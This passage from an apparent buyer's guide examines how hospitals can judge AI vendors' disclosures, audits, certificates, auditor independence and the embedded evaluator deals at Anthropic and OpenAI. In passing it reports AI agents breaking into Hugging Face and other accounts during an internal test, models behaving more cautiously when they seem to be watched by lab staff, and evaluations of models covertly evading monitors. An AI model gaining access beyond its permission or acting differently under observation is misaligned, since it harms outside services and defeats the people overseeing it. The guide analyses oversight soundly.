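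A vendor also gives up less by admitting something that is about to come out anyway. Hugging Face had announced the break-in before OpenAI knew of its own role, and had found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation, so it might have identified OpenAI without help. Outsiders would have had much more trouble discovering the alert of 27 June, so OpenAI's decision to publish it is better evidence of openness than its decision to accept responsibility in July.

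None of this shows that a vendor has disclosed everything. A company with ten embarrassing findings could publish two true ones, and customers couldn't tell that eight were missing. Seeing those two may even make customers less inclined to ask about others. They have some reason to ask, since METR has documented dozens more incidents of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. California also says that OpenAI has not answered detailed questions about other incidents, according to the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*.

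A customer can at least ask the vendor for a definite statement about what it has not disclosed. OpenAI partly did this on 28 July, when it said its review had not so far identified any other activity as severe or as large as the Hugging Face break-in. It added that its models had got into accounts on four other services during the same incident, and a few more during other tests. The statement could have been honest even though the Medicare access had already happened, because OpenAI did not learn of that access until August. A hospital could ask for a similar statement, renewed every three months, covering every unauthorised entry into an outside system, however small. The vendor might still miss an incident, but leaving out one it knew about would make the statement false.

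## What an outside audit or certificate can establish

A vendor that says it has disclosed every known incident could be wrong or lying, so a hospital will want someone outside the company to check. Vendors can describe at least four kinds of check as independent verification, but most would not cover that claim.

| Kind of check | What the outsider examines | What it can show | What it cannot show |
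|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party evaluation | One model, often for days or weeks | What the model did in particular tests | How the company makes decisions, or how the next version will behave |
| Audit | A company's claims and practices, against a stated standard and with non-public information | Whether the company did what it said, in the areas the auditor examined | Anything outside the scope and, in a shallow audit, deliberate concealment |
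| Certification | Often a management system | That the company has the policies, roles and procedures the standard requires | Whether a particular model is safe |
| Incident investigation | The records of one event | What happened, and perhaps why | How common such events are, or whether the fixes will work |

Apollo spent three days evaluating GPT-6 Astra, and METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI on an incident investigation after the Hugging Face break-in. Neither the evaluation nor the investigation was an audit, though a salesperson could easily describe both as audits.

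A bad result in an evaluation is usually more informative than a good one. If an evaluator sees a model break into a simulated hospital network, the model can do it. If the model doesn't break in during a week of testing, it may be unable to, or the tests may have been poor at drawing out the ability. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood says it is very difficult to ensure that results are very informative beyond the settings in which researchers tested the model. Incident investigators know a failure was realistic because it happened, but they can investigate only the failures that somebody noticed.

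### What counts as an audit

In January 2026, Miles Brundage and more than 30 other researchers published a detailed proposal for auditing frontier developers. They define such an audit as checking whether a developer's claims about safety and security are true, and assessing its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks require deep but secure access to non-public information. The proposal covers developers whose systems are no more than a year behind the best, and mainly those that keep their model weights private.

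Brundage published the proposal while launching AVERI, an institute that promotes such audits. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reported that the institute's funders include employees of leading AI companies and the AI Underwriting Company, which would gain if audits became normal. The proposal's estimates of cost and readiness come from people who want this market to grow, though that doesn't make the proposal wrong.

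The proposal sorts audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), according to how much confidence each supports.

| Level | Length | What the auditor gets | What the auditor still takes on trust | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off, plus a few internal documents and interviews | Most of what the company says about itself | $300,000–600,000 |
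| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some access to the model's inner workings, samples of training and testing logs, records of decisions and past incidents, and interviews across departments | That the parts examined are typical, and that the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to every model, continuous monitoring, and authority to examine any system or decision | That the monitoring works, and that at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
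| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, inspections of hardware and premises at short notice, and several independent audit teams | Chiefly that nobody has found a wholly new way to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year |

A typical AAL-1 conclusion would be that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a model can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. An AAL-2 auditor might report that it repeated the company's own tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure. The AAL-2 report is much more useful to a customer because the auditor has checked something the company claimed to have done.

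The biggest change comes between AAL-2 and AAL-3, because audits below AAL-3 can't reliably catch a company that sets out to deceive the auditor. They can catch carelessness, and at AAL-2 they can also catch a company that publishes only its most flattering results. In the earlier test of what a breach would cost, *p* was the chance that someone detects a secret breach. A lower-level audit raises *p* much more for a careless breach than for a planned one. AAL-2 can therefore reassure a hospital that doubts a vendor's competence, but it offers little reassurance about the vendor's honesty.

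Brundage and his co-authors recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, for example any that in the past year produced a system no more than three months behind the best at the time. They describe AAL-3 as very difficult today and AAL-4 as infeasible, though with enough investment AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027. They envision using AAL-4, for example, to check a safety agreement between the United States and China, where each side would expect the other to cheat.

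Cost is a poor excuse for a developer with billions of dollars in sales to stop at AAL-1, though staff time and the risk of leaking trade secrets are better ones.

Most current outside evaluations fall below the lowest level of this scale. According to the proposal, as of December 2025 most outside evaluators had no more access than an ordinary user, and auditing as it defines the term did not yet exist. The proposal also counts METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits, which is slightly inconsistent with that finding. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) describes Level 1 as similar to the outside evaluations that developers already use, which seems accurate only for the best of them.

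The paper predicted that AAL-2 would be feasible by the middle of 2026 if the industry invested in protecting trade secrets and standardising methods. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reported in September that there was still no standard for what a rigorous audit involves. So if a vendor claims to have had an AAL-2 audit, the hospital should ask whose methods the auditor used.

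### Why the audit has to reach inside the company

An accurate audit of one product can give a misleading picture of the company that makes it. Developers run many models at once, including research versions that customers never see, and the public product may be the safest of them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were part of an internal test with some safeguards switched off. An auditor who had examined only the released version of ChatGPT could have written an accurate, favourable report that week and missed the attack.

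The same model can behave differently from one product to the next, and safe parts can combine into something unsafe. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may carry it out when another program splits the task into innocent-looking steps. A developer may also protect its public service well but its model weights badly, and a thief who stole the weights could run the model without any of the safeguards the auditor approved.

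Testing a model would not reveal errors of judgement by the vendor's staff. An auditor would have had to read incident records or interview the staff involved to discover that OpenAI's staff had seen no need to step in after the alert of 27 June. AAL-2 includes both, but an AAL-1 auditor would probably have seen neither the records nor the right people. Nobody can know whether an auditor who did see them would have given better advice.

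The proposal leaves out companies that build on other developers' models without significantly extending them, which may include the specialist vendor that sells a hospital its note-writing software. According to the proposal, an audit of such a vendor would be fully credible only if someone had also audited the underlying model. Even an excellent audit of the developer would not show that the vendor's summaries are accurate, and this limit matters just as much to a hospital.

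### What ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2 examine

Vendors also offer certificates and accountants' reports, which are easy to mistake for audits of safety. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard from 2023. ISO, the standards body, describes it as a set of requirements for establishing, maintaining and continually improving an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures through which an organisation handles AI. Its subjects include leadership, risk assessment and the effects of AI systems on people, according to ISO's *Information technology*. An accredited certifier audits the company in two stages, issues a certificate and then makes periodic checks, according to DQS's *ISO 42001 explained*. (DQS sells this service.)

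The certifier checks whether the company has a suitable procedure for assessing risks and follows it, but the company decides how many invented drug allergies are too many. AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* similarly contrasts the standard's focus on organisational practices with the EU AI Act's focus on the safety of individual AI systems.

A SOC 2 report is an accountant's opinion on the controls that protect a service, under standards from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). In a Type 1 report, the accountant considers whether the company has described its controls fairly and designed them suitably. A Type 2 report is stronger evidence because it also covers whether the controls worked over a period. According to METR's *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025), METR was responsible for choosing the applicable criteria, identifying the risks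 and stating the controls, as is normal for SOC 2, and the auditor gave an opinion on the description and the design. That opinion doesn't cover how well METR evaluates models, and a SOC 2 report on a developer doesn't cover whether its models are safe.

A vendor can hold both documents and still sell something dangerous. Suppose its software invents a drug allergy in one summary out of 500. The vendor assesses the risk, has a senior manager accept it and reviews it after six months, as its procedures require. It also encrypts patients' records and limits who can open them. The vendor could well qualify for the certificate and a clean SOC 2 report, while a hospital producing 100 summaries a day would get a false allergy about every five days.

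An audit of how a vendor protects customer data does not establish how its AI will behave. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), dated 28 July, lists the business products that independent auditors cover under SOC 2 and two ISO standards for security and privacy. About two weeks earlier, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI presents these assessments to customers as evidence that it can protect their data, which is a separate matter from what its experimental agents do to other companies. xAI also emphasised security when it launched business versions of its chatbot Grok, and said that all of them complied with SOC 2. Techzine's *Is Grok enterprise ready?* observed that repeated controversies had meanwhile brought Grok into disrepute.

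When Anthropic obtained ISO/IEC 42001 certification in January 2025, it presented the certificate as evidence about safety, hoping it would provide "further assurance" of its "strong commitment to AI safety" (Anthropic, 2025). Anthropic accurately said that the certificate covered its management system. But it also said that the certificate built on its Responsible Scaling Policy, and a hurried buyer could have concluded that the certifier had approved the promises in that policy. Thirteen months later, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. A management-system standard would not normally prevent that, provided the company followed its own procedure for changing policies.

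IBM did more to blur the distinction between certifying an organisation and certifying a model. One of its vice-presidents said it had earned the certification "for our flagship Granite models" and called Granite the first open model family to meet the standard. The standard covers how an organisation manages AI, so a model cannot meet it. IBM also said that its openness and certified governance gave businesses more confidence in using Granite for their most critical work. A business could reasonably have a little more confidence in IBM's record-keeping, but it would still have to test Granite on that work.

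xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) "references" ISO/IEC 42001. This looser wording deserves even less weight, because a company can reference a standard without any outside check. A buyer should ask for the certificate and read which parts of the company it covers.

### Six questions for any report

A buyer can use the same questions for an evaluation, an audit, a certificate or an investigation:

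1. Which version of the model did the outsider examine, and with which instructions and safeguards?
2. What access did the outsider have to the model, internal documents and staff?
3. How long did the work take, and how many people did it?
4. Against what standard did they judge the results?
5. What did they ask for and not get, and what did the company exclude from the start?
6. Can the customer read the full report?

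METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, published in August 2026, does fairly well. It covered agents in an internal test, so its findings do not transfer directly to the products a hospital would buy. The investigators had deep access by current standards, because they could read what individual agents had done and thought. But they had only six days. Reading all of the more than 70,000 messages and files in that time would have meant nearly 3,900 a day for each of the three investigators, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents.

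The investigators were trying to find out what had happened, so there was no pass mark and a customer can't say that OpenAI "passed". The largest gap is on the fifth question. OpenAI had kept the events in May and its planned fixes out of scope, so the investigators could not tell a customer whether OpenAI should have acted sooner or whether the fixes would work. METR does well on the last question because it published its own account, which customers could compare with OpenAI's.

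Certificates usually give customers little detail about the audit. A certificate may be one page, with the useful details in the auditor's working report. SOC 2 reports provide more detail, and OpenAI lets customers request its report. A customer who requests one should read the description of what the auditor covered before reading the auditor's opinion.

Avani Desai recommends much the same questions. She warns that an evaluator can agree to a narrow scope and issue a favourable report that customers then mistake for a broader endorsement (Desai 2026, *Schellman CEO*). She runs Schellman, which certified both Anthropic and IBM and would benefit if the White House Accord's signatories had to hire accredited assessors. Her warning is still convincing, partly because it applies to her own firm's certificates.

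### Models that change faster than audits

If a developer updates its model every month, the report from a four-month audit will describe a version that customers no longer use.

Brundage and his co-authors propose checking each part of a company about as often as it changes. Auditors would review governance and safety culture once or twice a year, and training runs, releases and serious incidents as they happen. Automatic monitoring would cover the behaviour of systems in use. A certificate would lapse or drop to a lower level after any material change. Brundage and his co-authors concede that nobody has agreed how large a change must be to count as material. This is a serious gap, because a vendor that decides for itself could call almost any update minor.

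A more modest version already exists. Desai praises a joint offering from the AICPA and the AI Underwriting Company. It combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1, a certification that includes retesting AI agents every quarter. Quarterly retesting is better than an annual check, but a vendor that changed its model the day after a test could sell the new version for almost three months before the next test.

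The objection that findings go out of date with each new release applies much more to tests of models than to audits of how a vendor makes decisions. If an auditor finds that a product manager can overrule the safety team without recording a reason, that will probably still be true after the next release, and perhaps after the next five.

Faster testing also would not help much if models recognise their testers. In August 2026 the nonprofit lab Transluce reported an experiment that gave models the same tasks but varied who appeared to be asking. The differences were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when the person seemed to work for an AI lab. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do.

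Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour when nothing in its input indicates that it is being watched. Steinhardt objects that random samples don't let auditors anticipate new problems. Both are probably right, because samples of real use can show how often familiar errors occur, which is most of what a hospital needs to know about its summaries, but they are a poor way to discover whether a model could help with a weapon.

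### Too few qualified auditors

Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, since nobody can audit work they do not understand. He also says they need access to people more than to documents, because a million documents are as useless to auditors as none. Few organisations could supply such a team. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes Anthropic and OpenAI as seeking support from a handful of small groups, such as METR, Apollo and Transluce.

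Under the January proposal, a lead auditor would take responsibility for the whole audit and hire specialists in fields such as biosecurity or computer security, so that no single organisation needs every skill. Large accounting firms could work with small AI research groups, and academics could train to do some of the testing. The proposal also suggests limited legal protection for auditors who act in good faith, because a small nonprofit might otherwise refuse to examine the riskiest systems for fear of a lawsuit.

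One proposal for maintaining quality is to accredit auditors, with a basic qualification and additional ones for specialities. People without accreditation could still do limited technical work. An oversight body would inspect the auditors and could remove their credentials, as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board does for the firms that audit American public companies. California has already passed laws to set standards for verification organisations and create a registry of evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). ISO's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025) covers the competence of firms that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001, but a firm can be competent at that work without knowing how to test a model for hacking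 ability.

Strict accreditation could worsen the shortage at first by excluding people who already do useful work, while lax accreditation would produce plenty of auditors whose approval means little. The proposal acknowledges this problem and warns that demanding more than auditors can deliver encourages them to cut corners. For now, a hospital is probably better off with a three-week evaluation that states its limits clearly than with a sweeping audit by a team that lacked the people to do it. The hospital can ask for the names and specialities of those who did the work and compare them with the risks the report claims to cover.

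## Whether the auditor is free to report bad news

An auditor with all the right specialists can still leave the worst finding out of its report. In many industries, the company being audited chooses the auditor, pays it and decides whether to hire it again. Some of the best evidence on how much this matters comes from factories in western India.

### An experiment on pollution auditors

Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required many of its dirtier factories to submit an environmental audit every year. The factory hires and pays a certified auditor, who visits in three seasons, measures pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the state regulator. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. Yet the regulator, the auditors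 and the factories all agreed that the results were unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type, cost around 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the readings.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. They studied 473 factories in two industrial regions over two years and made four changes for a randomly chosen half of them:

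- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges arrived unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeat ones. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

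At the factories that kept the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported readings as within the legal limit, often only just within it. Auditors under the new arrangement were 80% less likely to do this, which would bring the rate down to about 6%. Average pollution at the factories they audited also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary), and the dirtiest factories made the largest cuts. They presumably expected the regulator to act on reports it could now believe.

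Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at the same time, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. Duflo and colleagues still found the improvement when they compared each firm's work under the two arrangements, so it did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. A buyer therefore can't rely on an auditor's reputation alone, because a firm that is strict under one set of terms may be lenient under another.

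The experiment does not isolate the effect of payment, because the researchers introduced all the changes together. They argue that the changes depend on each other. If nobody repeats the readings, a factory can still bribe an auditor who receives a generous flat fee. If factories can still choose their auditors, auditors will want a reputation for leniency even when somebody checks a fifth of their work.

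### How far this applies to AI

Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not hold in other sectors, and an AI audit is harder to check than a pollution reading. A second team can measure the same chimney with the same equipment, but two teams that test a model for attacks on forbidden targets can get very different results in good faith, as OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute did with GPT-6 Astra. An AI evaluator who wants to please a client could therefore choose a slightly easier test instead of inventing a result, and a repeat check would have trouble exposing it.

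Random assignment also requires enough auditors to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms working in the first year of the study, while AI developers rely on a handful of small groups. The Gujarat regulator could close a factory or have its electricity cut off, so factories had much more to fear from an honest report than most AI developers have today.

AI evaluators often publish under their own names, and other researchers read their work. The Gujarat auditors wrote for a regulator that mostly reviewed their reports as a formality. Public scrutiny might keep an AI evaluator more honest than a pollution auditor working on the same terms. It seems reasonable to expect some improvement from pooled funding in AI, but not 80%.

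### What to ask about the auditor's independence

A hospital that receives an outside report on a vendor should ask:

1. Who chose the auditor? It is best if the vendor did not, or at least chose from a list it does not control.
2. Who pays, and could the amount depend on the findings? The prospect of another contract counts as part of the payment.
3. What other business do the two companies share? An auditor that also sells the vendor's products could lose more by offending the vendor than the audit is worth.
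4. Who can end the work early? An unpaid evaluator can still lose its access to the models.
5. Who decides what the auditor publishes? A right to correct factual errors is much less worrying than a right to approve the whole report.
6. May staff speak freely to the auditor, without asking a manager first?

An auditor needs good answers to the last two questions as well as the others. It may be willing to report a failure but have signed away the right to publish it. Or it may never learn of the failure, because the people who know about it are not allowed to talk.

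### Anthropic and Accenture

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. Six days later the company chose Accenture, a large consulting firm, as the first. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators who can watch models develop in training, follow decisions about building and releasing them, and speak directly to employees. They could also verify that Anthropic is keeping its safety commitments, which is what a sceptical buyer wants. However, the tasks Anthropic lists for Accenture are testing and attacking models, assessing their alignment, and testing their safeguards. The list does not include verifying commitments, though it may be incomplete.

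Anthropic chose its evaluator, Accenture, and will pay it directly. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic said that in the long term, "funding should come from pooled or government sources". Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic is paying anyway because neither source exists yet. Anthropic deserves some credit for admitting a conflict of interest that customers might not have noticed, but admitting it does not remove it.

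Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Neither has promised to spend that much, and the money would cover much more than Accenture's fee. Still, it comes to at least $200 million a year for each company, while the January proposal for AI Assurance Levels estimated that its most demanding audits would cost several million dollars a year. A pool like Gujarat's would therefore cost a small fraction of what Anthropic alone expects to spend. It would be harder to find an organisation that developers would trust to hold the money and assign the auditors.

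Anthropic and Accenture also do a lot of other business together. In December 2025 they formed a joint group to train about 30,000 Accenture staff, and Amodei said that Accenture's use of the coding tool Claude Code would be "our largest ever deployment", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and Accenture Team to Help Businesses Deploy AI*. Anthropic also announced joint products for regulated industries, including health care. A hospital could therefore hire Accenture to install a system built on Claude, and then find that Accenture had also evaluated Claude.

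This could push Accenture either way. If Claude failed at a client's hospital, the client would blame Accenture as well, so Accenture has good reason to look for faults and tell Anthropic about them. It has less reason to publish them, since that could put off the clients it sells Claude to. Accenture also does not depend entirely on Anthropic. TechInformed reported that Accenture had announced a similar deal with OpenAI eight days before the December one. That makes it easier for Accenture to risk annoying Anthropic, but it also means Accenture earns money when businesses trust either company's models.

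Anthropic says that many details of its arrangement with Accenture are still being worked out and that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report their findings. So a buyer cannot yet assume that Accenture may publish a damaging result without permission. The arrangement isn't exclusive, and Anthropic said it might add other evaluators within weeks, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*. Adding others could help considerably, because an evaluator that kept quiet about a serious fault would look bad if another one, with different funding, reported it.

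### The researchers' letter and METR's funding

On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". Their minimum conditions, quoted in The Straits Times, are that frontier developers should not own or govern an evaluator or have other significant commercial business with it, and that the evaluator should not accept any payment or reward that depends on its findings.

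Accenture meets the condition on ownership. It seems unable to meet the condition on commercial business, unless "significant" has a very unusual meaning. Whether it meets the condition on payment depends on its contract. A flat fee would satisfy a narrow reading, but an evaluator might also expect a favourable report to win it more work, which could reasonably count as "other reward".

These minimum conditions allow a developer to pay its evaluator, so they are less strict than the Gujarat reform. That may be a sensible compromise while no pool exists to pay evaluators, since a ban on direct payment would leave only those that can raise money elsewhere.

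METR says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, and Anthropic is discussing an arrangement in which METR would do some embedded evaluation at METR's own expense. This addresses the most direct conflict of interest, because METR would not lose a fee by reporting bad news.

Critics, including former White House AI adviser David Sacks, still question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to The Straits Times. METR's funding rule does not fully resolve this objection. As METR states it, the rule covers companies and their executives, so it might not exclude a donor who had invested in Anthropic. A funding rule also cannot prevent evaluators from having friends or former colleagues at the companies they examine. The field is so small that a rule against such relationships might exclude most of the people who know how to do the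 work.

The objection would be stronger with an example of METR going easy on Anthropic or being unfairly harsh on a competitor. In November 2026, METR published an assessment of how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up the development of its models. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) says the assessment caused concern that leading companies were nearing AI that could build more powerful AI on its own. This is some evidence that METR will publish alarming findings about Anthropic, but not strong evidence, because a report that a company's AI is remarkably capable may also impress its customers. A buyer could check each METR report for stated ties and give extra weight to conclusions that an evaluator with different donors also reached.

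An evaluator that refuses a developer's money can still need its permission to publish. METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the published account. METR (2026) disclosed both facts at the top of that account, which is good practice, but readers could not tell whether METR would have written anything different without the review.

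### OpenAI's four agreements

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded to Anthropic's pledge in September by promising outside evaluators "employee-like access" too. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said it would give assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs. The table lists the terms of each agreement. A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved partway through training, and reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good results.

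| Evaluator | What it will examine | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, with agreed models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records, and approved staff | Two reports, from which OpenAI may have confidential evidence removed |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, records of the model's behaviour and monitoring records from that run | OpenAI's general rules on publication and disclosure periods |
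| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests are good enough and cover enough | Six weeks with agreed models, test results, safety documents and approved researchers | No public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some published |

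The agreements give the evaluators some freedom. Within its chosen training run, METR can set its own priorities and decide how to test the model, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026). An evaluator that chooses its own tests can look for problems the developer did not think of. METR and OpenAI were still discussing the scope of a second assessment, which would test how well OpenAI's monitoring catches misbehaviour.

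OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's first assessment is narrower than the one METR proposed in October. METR had wanted to survey misbehaviour broadly, ideally with access to code and infrastructure like that of an employee studying similar questions, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but OpenAI wrote the footnote.) With the narrower scope, METR might find every fault in one training run but miss a worse one in another.

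Goodfire's agreement looks the least like an audit. Goodfire will use its own software to help OpenAI find and correct unwanted behaviour, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's staff. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, compares this to contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but it might receive another offer, so it still has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but a hospital should not treat it as an outside opinion on them.

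A larger gap is that none of the four evaluators is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, as thezvi points out. The closest is a follow-up of about eight weeks that Transluce and OpenAI intend to conduct in early 2027 on how test results affect decisions to release models. OpenAI presented the agreements as support for its commitments under the White House Accord. They may satisfy the accord but still fall short of what Altman promised.

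OpenAI says in its defence that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said assessors were getting deep access to the tools and models that matter most for checking key safety claims. This is a fair defence of a pilot, since most outside evaluators have had much less access and OpenAI voluntarily chose critics as capable as METR and Apollo. It would be more convincing if OpenAI had given a date by which access would reach the level Altman promised.

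### Who decides what Apollo can publish

Under the terms Apollo has described, OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo if sharing it is technically infeasible or would endanger security or intellectual property. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold data merely because they are unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. The same limit applies when OpenAI asks Apollo to remove confidential evidence from a report.

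This promise will be hard to enforce. If Apollo found that a model can get past its monitors, the finding would be unfavourable to OpenAI and the details would help an attacker, so OpenAI could have both an honest and a self-interested reason to remove the same paragraph. Apollo's best protection is that it can explain how removals affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. A reader who sees "we found no evidence of subversion" should therefore check whether Apollo also explains any missing evidence.

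Apollo cannot publish information from its conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes, but Apollo might hear a true account of a serious problem from an employee and be able to publish only that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

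These terms still seem better than the ones METR accepted in June, which required OpenAI's approval for the whole post. Apollo can at least tell readers that something is missing and why that matters.

OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports this as one of seven principles for outside assessors that OpenAI set out in September, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* provides for disclosure periods. Computer security researchers commonly accept such delays, because publishing a flaw before there is a fix can help criminals. But a hospital may go on using the faulty product during the delay. The hospital should ask what the maximum delay is, and whether OpenAI will warn affected customers privately in the meantime.

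### Whether staff can talk

Apollo may interview only employees whom OpenAI has approved. It can suggest people, and OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to others. If any other employee approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. That employee therefore could not discuss a problem with Apollo in any detail without OpenAI knowing.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read Slack, where staff message one another. She values interviews because employees can tell outsiders what they are missing. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) makes a similar argument for outside testing in general, listing protection against blind spots among its benefits.

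A company has decent reasons to keep outsiders from reading its internal messages, which may include customers' data and staff members' private affairs. The restriction on interviews is more worrying, and it could do harm even if OpenAI acts in good faith. Shortly before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's leaders did not know the significance of what an internal team had already noticed. If an evaluator had asked them then whom to interview, they could easily have left out the people who knew most.

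Employees also need to believe that it is safe to talk. OpenAI made this harder to believe in early October 2026, when it dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Korbak and Wang, who had all been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack. According to thezvi's summary, the ostensible reason was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. He leaves open whether the dismissals were justified.

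The three have since criticised the November agreements. They think the agreements retreat from Altman's pledge and make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants to. Balesni recalled that, in the week of the dismissal, outside auditors were negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access, although Altman had already promised them the same access as an employee. When Balesni asked colleagues why these conversations were happening at all, "Nobody had a good answer".

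Two explanations fit what OpenAI and the researchers have said. The three may have passed on material that any careful company would protect, such as details an attacker could use, and OpenAI might have dismissed them no matter who received it. Or they may have told outside investigators something relevant to safety that OpenAI preferred to keep private. To tell which is closer to the truth, an outsider would need to know what they shared and with whom, whether a clear rule forbade it, and how OpenAI had treated other staff who did something similar. A one-line summary of the accusation includes none of this, and former employees who have just lost their jobs are not neutral witnesses.

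The dismissals could discourage other staff from talking openly to Apollo, whichever explanation is right. An engineer who doesn't know exactly what the three did wrong cannot be sure of avoiding the same mistake, so the safest course is to tell Apollo as little as possible. OpenAI may be unable to publish the details of a personnel matter, but it could publish the rule on what any employee may tell an embedded assessor without asking permission.

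OpenAI says its existing policy on raising concerns prohibits retaliation against employees who do so and confirms their right to report to government agencies such as the Securities and Exchange Commission and California's attorney general. Apollo and METR are not government agencies, so an employee could reasonably wonder whether the same protection covers talking to them. OpenAI could settle this by naming them in the policy.

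## Looking at what the vendor did when keeping its word was expensive

Even an independent auditor can report only on what a vendor has done so far, and most promises are easy to keep until the vendor has a good reason to break them. Suppose a vendor promises never to sell patients' records. If nobody offers to buy them, an honest vendor will behave the same as one that is waiting for a good price, so the customer learns nothing about which kind it has until someone makes an offer.

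The odds calculation used earlier for marketing claims shows how much. Call a vendor sincere if it means to keep the promise even at a real loss, and suppose a buyer starts with even odds that the vendor is sincere. (All the figures here are invented.) If 95% of sincere vendors would make the pledge, and 90% of insincere ones would too, hearing it hardly matters:

0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 51%

Now suppose that keeping the pledge becomes expensive. Perhaps 60% of sincere vendors would keep it, since some would find that they couldn't afford to, and 30% of insincere ones would keep it for reasons of their own. A buyer who had started from even odds and saw the vendor keep its word would now think:

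0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.3) ≈ 67%

That is an improvement, but it leaves a one-in-three chance that the vendor is insincere. If the vendor broke the pledge, the buyer's estimate would fall to 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.7), or about 36%. As Spence's condition implies, the result depends heavily on the 30%, so a buyer has to ask what a purely commercial company would have done in the same position.

### Anthropic and the Defense Department

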